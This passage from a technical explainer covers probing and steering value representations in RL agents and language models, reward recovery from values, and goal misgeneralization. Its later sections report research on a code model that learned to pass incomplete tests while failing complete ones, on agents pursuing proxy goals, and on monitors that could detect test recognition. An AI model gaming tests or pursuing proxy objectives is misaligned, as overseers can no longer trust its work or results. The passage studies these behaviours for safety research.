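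### Why a probe's direction can be a poor way to steer

To test whether the model uses a decoded value, researchers edit the activations and see whether its choices change. Adding the probe's weight vector to the activations raises the probe's reading, but this vector may not be the direction in which activations move when the value changes.

Suppose one activation equals the value plus some noise, and a second equals the noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. A rise in the value raises only the first activation, but steering along the probe's weights would also lower the second.

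Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions, from one adjusted for noise in this way to the plain difference between two classes' average activations. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for probing was. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, probe weights had a median cosine similarity of only 0.23 to 0.30 with the direction along which the activations varied with the label.

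### Learning the direction from natural changes

Luo and colleagues' alternative, Natural Value Transport, estimates how activations change when action values change. For each pair of cases i, they take the difference in activations, Δhᵢ, and the difference in value, Δvᵢ, and fit a linear map B from value differences to activation differences. In WebShop, where the value difference is a single number, the ridge regression has a simple solution:

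B = Σᵢ wᵢ Δvᵢ Δhᵢ / (Σᵢ wᵢ Δvᵢ² + λ)

The weights wᵢ keep states with many pairs from dominating, and λ is the regularisation penalty. B is therefore an average of activation differences between better and worse products, weighted most heavily towards pairs with large value differences. This is close to the plain class difference that Sadeghi and Becker found to steer better.

In the grid, the two prompts in each pair differ only in one square, which is free in the first and blocked in the second. The fitted probe gives the value difference as four numbers, one for each move. To steer the agent, Luo and colleagues specify a change that lowers the distance for the move the probe prefers and raises it for the model's original choice. They multiply this change by B and add the result to the activations.

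The experiment compared Natural Value Transport with four controls. The first edits along the probe's direction by the amount that should produce the requested change in the readout. The second uses the same direction but matches the size of the Natural Value Transport edit. The third shuffles the learned map, and the fourth adds a random vector of the same size. The experiment measured how much each edit raised the log-probability of the preferred action relative to the alternative as the edit was made stronger.

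The first control had little effect at any layer. The larger probe edit worked at some layers, but not consistently across tasks. Natural Value Transport shifted preferences more reliably, mainly in the later layers. Neither the shuffled nor the random edit reproduced this pattern, so the size of the edit alone can't explain the effect.

The learned direction may still encode information other than value. In the grid, marking a square as blocked changes the represented map as well as the distances, so the edit could make the model avoid a move as if an obstacle were in the way. In WebShop, better products have descriptions that match the request more closely, and the edit might strengthen that feature directly. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that, in the grid, other information may change along with value.

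Some edits were also unnaturally large. For the two Qwen models in the grid, the requested change was equivalent to raising one move's distance by 6.25 steps and lowering the other's by the same amount, but no two squares on an open 5×5 grid are more than eight steps apart.

### Effects on complete episodes

A further experiment used the probe to select the preferred action at each step and Natural Value Transport to make the edit. The last column shows how often the edit changed the chosen action.

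| Task and model | Episodes | Success or reward, before → after | Loop rate, before → after | Choices changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 0.14 → 0.30 | 85% → 64% | 24.2% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 100 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 43% → 38% | 16.9% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 0.59 → 0.68 | 41% → 32% | 37.3% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 671 | 0.473 → 0.501 | 7.2% → 6.1% | 42.3% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 503 | 0.417 → 0.458 | 15.5% → 14.9% | 16.5% |
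| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 454 | 0.358 → 0.452 | 2.0% → 1.8% | 55.1% |

All six outcomes improved, but the two smaller gains in the grid are uncertain. With 100 episodes, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 percentage points if the runs were independent, but running both versions on the same maps should reduce it.

These runs compare steering only with no steering, so the gain in the grid could have other causes. An agent stuck in a loop may benefit from almost any change of action, so random edits that changed as many choices might also raise success. Luo and colleagues also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the grid with the highest-scoring valid move, which could account for part of the gain if they did this only in the steered runs. Repeating the episodes with the shuffled edits and the same replacement rule would control for both.

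Better outcomes after steering don't identify the value function either. For any policy π, switching to the action with the highest Q^π in every state can't lower the expected return, so steering by an accurate on-policy value should help. Steering by the distance to the goal should help too. In WebShop, the labels describe the unsteered model, so they become less accurate as the edits change its behavior.

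### Represented, used, and which value

If an edit changes the model's choices and comparable controls don't, something in the edited direction affects those choices. A failed edit is harder to interpret. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) shows that a small edit's effect on a language model's output is the product of three factors: how sensitive the output is to movement in that direction, how much room the context leaves for the concept to become more likely, and whether the movement favours that concept over others. Any of these can be close to zero in a particular context, so an edit can fail there even if the model uses the concept elsewhere. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to directions that strongly affect the output, steering improved by 17% to 118% and detection accuracy fell by only 3%.

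The gridworld study in *The belief-action gap* also shows that the result depends on the kind of edit. When the researchers added a direction associated with one action, the model switched to that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as when they added a random direction. When they instead replaced the activations of up to 12 tokens with those from another decision, the model switched to that decision's action in 20.8% of cases. The researchers conclude that the small edits failed to control the action, which doesn't prove that the information was unused. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) draws no conclusion from its steering test because the method had failed a preliminary check.

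Removing a probe's direction is another option, and it sometimes has a clear effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), deleting such a direction from one layer of a language model changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. Luo and colleagues didn't report a similar deletion for value. That experiment would test whether the models' good choices depend on the decoded quantity.

Even a successful edit doesn't show which value function the model uses, because the directions for V^π and V* can overlap. In the arithmetic puzzle, the directions for the two labels have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so an edit along one moves the reading along the other by half as much, and an effect on behaviour could come from either.

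A more selective edit would change the V^π readout and leave the V* readout fixed. Suppose the network's features separate the two values at the junction near the pit, and the edit lowers only the on-policy value of the turn toward A. If the model then turns toward B more often, its choice depends on something closer to V^π than to V*. But the edited quantity could be a simpler signal of danger near the pit. To identify it as a value, the experimenter would have to show that it tracks the agent's expected return across states with different risks and distances.

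## What a mismatch says about the policy's learned objective

If a readout is a value function, it is the value of some reward, and we want to know which one. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward from its behaviour. Starting from a value function is simpler, because we only have to rearrange the Bellman equation to get the reward.

### Recovering a reward from a value

Solving the on-policy Bellman equation for the expected reward gives:

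r(s) = V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)]

Here E averages over the policy's actions and the environment's responses. From square A beside the pit, the policy reaches the next square (worth 0.855) nine times in ten and the pit (worth 0) otherwise. The expected next value is 0.7695, and 0.731 − 0.95 × 0.7695 = 0, which is the true reward.

An analyst who mistakes the same readout for V* does a different calculation. An optimal agent never slips, so the analyst treats the next square as certain:

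0.731 − 0.95 × 0.855 = −0.081

The risk of slipping looks like a penalty of 0.081 for standing on A and 0.095 for standing on the next square. The safe corridor gets no penalty, as if the agent's objective penalized being at the edge of the pit.

The opposite mistake, averaging over the policy's slips when the readout is V*, makes the danger at A look like a reward of 0.9025 − 0.95 × 0.855 = 0.090.

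Such errors matter to anyone who uses the recovered reward. If an agent that never slips were trained with the two penalties, it would value A at 0.731 and turn toward B at the junction, even though A is the better choice for it.

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes a link between reward and behaviour, called a behavioural model, and a common choice is that behaviour is optimal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that no realistic behavioural model will be completely correct. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that even a very mild error in the model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. That analysis covers inference from actions. When the reward is instead recovered from values using the right Bellman equation, readout errors of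 at most e change it by at most (1 + γ)e. For e = 0.05, this bound is 0.098, which is more than the apparent penalty at A.

### What values add to behaviour

Values can still reveal more about a reward than behaviour does. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) works out which rewards are consistent with a perfectly observed policy or value function when the environment's dynamics and the discount factor are known. An optimal policy shows only which actions are best, so any reward that makes the same actions best remains possible. An action-value function, whether Q^π or Q*, determines the expected reward of every action in every state. It leaves open only how that reward is split among an action's possible outcomes. If an action leads to two squares equally often, rewards of 1 and 1 give the same expected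 reward as 2 and 0.

This result assumes that the analyst knows whether the action values are Q^π or Q*. The step forward from A has a Q^π of 0.812, which implies a reward of zero when the analyst correctly uses the average action value at the next square, 0.855. An analyst who mistook 0.812 for Q* would use the highest action value there, 0.95, and infer a penalty of 0.090.

State values determine the reward less fully than action values do. V^π gives only the average reward over the policy's actions. An average of zero at A could mean that there is no reward, or that each step forward carries a penalty of 0.01 and falling into the pit earns a reward of 0.09. V* gives the reward of the best action, if the analyst knows which action that is. For the other actions, it gives only an upper limit on the reward.

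The formula also produces a reward function from functions that aren't values. It would assign one to CLIP, an image encoder that takes no actions, if applied to the probe that Zhang and colleagues fitted on it. If the experimenter fitted the probe to V* on the same states, the formula mostly returns the reward used to compute the labels, which is the same circularity as in the Bellman test.

### Shaping, discounting and scale

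Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which hints a designer can add to a reward without changing the best policy. Their answer starts from a potential Φ, which can be any function of the state, and adds this amount to the reward for each move from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a path, the discounted potentials cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, provided Φ is zero where episodes end. Shaping therefore changes the return of every path from a given state by the same amount, so the best action stays the same. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, slides on the paper, shows that shaping lowers the value of each state by exactly Φ(s), under any policy. If the designer chooses Φ = V*, the optimal value becomes zero everywhere and the optimal behaviour doesn't change.

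A mismatch with V* can't prove on its own that a network has learned a different objective. For any readout U that equals V* where episodes end, shaping the reward with the potential Φ = V* − U makes U the optimal value and leaves the best policy unchanged.

In the pit example, two rewards give a careful agent the same state values but different behavior. Under the two apparent penalties alone, the agent would value A at 0.731, B at 0.857 and the junction at 0.815, and it would turn toward B. Adding a reward of 0.120 for stepping onto A from the junction and a penalty of 0.043 for stepping onto B gives the original reward with shaping. The state values stay the same, but the agent now turns toward A. Action values do distinguish the two rewards, since the turn toward A is worth 0.694 with the penalties alone and 0.815 with the shaped reward. Experiments that aim to recover an objective should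 therefore decode action values.

Other additions to the reward can change behaviour. Klassen quotes the designers of a simulated bicycle rider, who rewarded it for riding toward the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles near the start. Ng and colleagues prove that, without further knowledge of the environment, potential-based shaping and multiplication by a positive number are the only changes guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

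The discount factor is also unknown, so discounting and a penalty per step can explain the same values. In the safe corridor, the value is 0.857 three steps from the goal and 0.9025 two steps from it. With γ = 0.95, the recovered reward for the step between them is zero. Assuming γ = 0.9 instead gives a reward of 0.045, and assuming γ = 0.99 gives a penalty of 0.036.

The probe's scale and offset affect the recovered reward too. If the readout is cV + b, the recovered reward is c times the true one plus b(1 − γ), so an offset of 0.5 adds 0.025 to the reward at every step. In a task that ends at the goal, this can look like a reward for taking longer. Setting the readout to 1 at the goal and 0 in the pit, as in the Bellman test, fixes both c and b. But it assumes that the network assigns the goal and the pit the same values as the experimenter, which is part of what the inference was meant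 to establish.

### Patterns of mismatch and how to test them

Most mismatches have at least one explanation that involves the agent's objective and one that doesn't.

| Pattern | Competing explanations | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Below V* but equal to V^π | A forecast of the policy's own mistakes, or a penalty on the states where it makes them | Make the mistakes harmless and see whether the readout rises |
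| Above V^π | General optimism, or the value of a better policy | Add a risk that no policy can avoid and see whether the readout falls |
| Steeper fall with distance | A short horizon, a risk of failure, or a distance feature | Offer a small near reward and a large far one where the policy makes no mistakes; add walls |
| Fits a proxy reward after the environment changes | The policy pursues the proxy, or the network only predicts reward from it | Compare the readout with the policy's choices in the changed environment |

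For the first pattern, the experimenter could put a railing along the pit. This raises V^π at A from 0.731 to 0.903 without changing the distance to the goal or the rewards. If the readout tracks V^π, it should rise to 0.903 too. If the network instead represents standing beside the pit as carrying a penalty, the readout should stay at 0.731. The test requires a network trained with railings present, since otherwise it could not have learned what they do.

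A readout that rises to 0.903 predicts mistakes, but it doesn't show the policy's learned objective. Every policy has an expected return under the training reward, even one that always walks left. A network could represent that return accurately even if its actions had nothing to do with the reward.

When a readout exceeds V^π, it helps to compare it with V* first. No policy's expected return can exceed V* in a single-agent task, so a well-calibrated readout above V* must be an error or the value of a different reward. If the readout lies between V^π and V*, the experimenter can test whether it tracks V* or is generally optimistic by adding slippery ground that makes every agent fall into the pit one time in ten. This lowers the optimal value of A to 0.731, while a generally optimistic estimate stays high.

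A forecast that leaves out only the agent's own mistakes is the same function as V*, so a probe can't distinguish a network that overestimates its own skill from one that represents what a better policy could do. The choice at the junction gives a clue, since an agent that acts on V* turns toward A. When Luo and colleagues' language models chose a worse action than the one the probe ranked first, either a hidden objective or unreliable use of the estimate could explain it.

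A steeper fall with distance could reflect the objective (a short horizon) or the policy's skill, because a constant risk of failure acts like extra discounting. Suppose the agent can choose between a reward of 0.4 two steps away and a reward of 1 ten steps away. At γ = 0.95 with no mistakes, these are worth 0.36 and 0.60, so the far reward is better. At γ = 0.855, they are worth 0.29 and 0.21, so the near reward is better. A policy with γ = 0.95 and a 10% chance of failing on each step gets the same values as at γ = 0.855, so its choice of the near reward isn't evidence of a short horizon. In a safe corridor where the policy makes no mistakes, only an agent with a short horizon would choose the near reward.

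Changing the size of the reward should distinguish a distance feature from a value function. If the agent can see that the goal's reward has doubled, any value function doubles while the distance stays the same. Adding walls should also help separate value from straight-line distance, which Fang and Rajan decoded better than V* in an open grid.

### CoinRun: a critic and an actor that disagreed

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested trained agents on levels where a proxy for the training reward no longer matched it. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

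On 950 images from different stages of levels, the critic's output was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Reading the objective from the critic would therefore suggest that the agent's goal was to reach the wall.

To test whether the agent's goal was to reach the end wall, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. An agent with that goal should stop at the wall or return to it. In all 114 cases, the agent ran through the wall and kept going right, although the critic's output was highest just before the wall. They conclude that the actor had learned to move right and the critic to value the wall, and they call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". Inferring the agent's goal from the critic's output would therefore have misdescribed the actor's behavior.

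The critic may not have had a goal. In training, an agent near the wall was about to collect the coin, so the wall predicted the return as well as the coin did. The critic could therefore estimate V^π accurately without using the coin. At a wall with no coin, its high estimate was wrong for both V^π and V*. The estimate fell beyond the wall, possibly because that space was unfamiliar.

The researchers compared a critic's output with an actor's behaviour and did not decode a value from the actor's layers. But some studies, including the Pong experiment, train probes to predict the critic's output. In CoinRun, a successful probe of this kind could have recovered the value of reaching the wall from a policy that runs straight through it.

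Naderi and colleagues describe a similar shortcut in their Crafter critic, which uses the agent's inventory to measure progress through an episode with limited reward. If the agent could earn the same rewards again, this shortcut would make the critic underestimate value even if the agent's objective had not changed.

### Proxy goals in gridworlds

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), defines the levels needed for such tests. A level is proxy-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy reward is suboptimal for the true reward. In one of the paper's gridworlds, a mouse must find cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze, and the proxy reward is for reaching that corner. Most levels with the cheese elsewhere distinguish the two rewards, just as discriminating states distinguish value functions.

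If these levels are rare in training, a policy can pursue the proxy everywhere and lose little average return. For example, when returns lie between 0 and 1 and 1% of training levels are distinguishing, it loses at most 0.01 in average return. In the experiments, standard training produced agents that followed the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training levels in two of the three gridworlds, and about 1% in the third.

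The alternative trains the agent on levels where its estimated regret is highest. Regret is the gap V* − V^π at the start of a level, so a policy that pursues the wrong goal has high regret on distinguishing levels. The strongest version, which computed the best possible return exactly, largely prevented the problem at every positive proportion of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%. With a cruder estimate of regret, the same method did worse than standard training in the most complex gridworld.

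Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured returns, not decoded values, but their agents would suit a value probe. An experimenter could fit the same kind of probe to an agent that goes to the corner and an agent that goes to the cheese, using levels where the cheese is in the corner, then apply both probes to levels where the cheese is elsewhere. If each readout peaks where its agent goes, the decoded value tracks the agent's learned objective. If both peak at the cheese, the corner-seeking agent represents the true reward without pursuing it.

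The probe itself could create a misleading peak. Suppose a layer represents both the distance to the cheese and the distance to the corner. If the probe is fitted on levels with the cheese in the corner, the two distances are identical, so ridge regression gives them equal weight when they are on the same scale. The readout on new levels then mixes the two distances, whatever the agent pursues. Comparing agents with the same probing procedure can help expose this problem, as can fitting separate probes to the two rewards on levels where the distances differ.

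### Two rewards in one language model

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for information about an intended reward and a proxy reward in the same network. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems, using a proxy reward for passing an incomplete set of tests. The intended reward was based on a complete set. By the end of training, the model's pass rate on the incomplete tests was 0.86. Its pass rate on the complete tests had fallen to 0.12 from a peak of 0.49.

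The researchers gave the model finished solutions and asked whether each was correct and whether the incomplete tests would accept it. A finished solution leaves no further actions to take, so V^π and V* are equal and depend only on the choice of reward. Other language models rated what the model went on to write, and directions in its activations just before the answer separated high from low ratings with an AUROC of 0.86 for correctness and 0.90 for acceptance by the tests. The directions therefore predict the model's stated assessment, which may differ from the true test result.

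In a further experiment, the researchers switched the reward to the complete tests partway through training. The share of the model's solutions that passed the incomplete tests but failed the complete ones fell from 0.40 to 0.06 within 20 training steps, and later to 0.03. But the model's score for identifying the gap between the two sets of tests, when asked about such solutions, stayed at about 0.73. When the researchers switched the reward back to the incomplete tests, the share reached 0.25 in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original training.

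The model thus retained information about both rewards while its behaviour moved from one to the other. The 0.73 score came from written answers, not a probe, but a value probe has the same limitation, because finding the value of a proxy reward would not show that the policy currently pursues it. However, deleting the decoded directions, together with a third direction for reasoning about how to exploit the gap, lowered the share of solutions that passed only the incomplete tests by 26 percentage points. It also increased ordinary failures, so the edit did more than remove one objective.

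### Is there an objective to find?

Reading objectives from values could be useful because activations may reveal a policy's objective before its behaviour does. Some checkpoints that Beigi and colleagues examined scored high on the questions about the tests but exploited the gap in fewer than 5% of solutions. Twenty steps later, the average rate for these checkpoints was 37%. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a difference between a model's internal value estimate and its behaviour might also reveal that the model recognises a test. A monitor based on this difference would first need to rule out ordinary mistakes, which also make value and behaviour differ.

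A policy can also represent information that has little effect on what it does. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that linear probes on two robot policies identified the instructed target almost perfectly, although the robots often failed to select it. The probes used activations from the instruction, which names the target, so the target was easy to decode. The result still shows that the goal a probe decodes may not be the goal the robot pursues.

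A policy may also have no single objective. Finding a reward that fits its behaviour doesn't show that it has one, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent rewarded for opening chests collected more keys than it needed, and sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. One could call this an objective of approaching anything that looks like a key, or just a habit that worked in training. The CoinRun agent missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, so an objective of moving right doesn't fully explain its behaviour.

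Langosco and colleagues make the question testable by comparing two explanations of a path through a gridworld. Either the policy is an agent pursuing some goal square, or it is a device following an arbitrary rule. They add up the path's probability over many possible goals and over many possible rules, then compare the totals. A policy that reliably went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. A policy that had memorised one route and moved randomly elsewhere had a probability of 0.07. The calculation is intractable for large environments, and the result depends on which goals and rules the researcher considers plausible in advance.

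An experimenter can run a similar comparison on a recovered reward without the full calculation. They recover the reward in one set of environments, compute the best behaviour under it in new ones, and check whether this predicts the policy's choices better than a simple rule does. In CoinRun, a reward recovered from the critic would predict that the agent stops at the permeable wall or returns to it, but in all 114 cases the agent keeps moving right, as a simple rule would predict.
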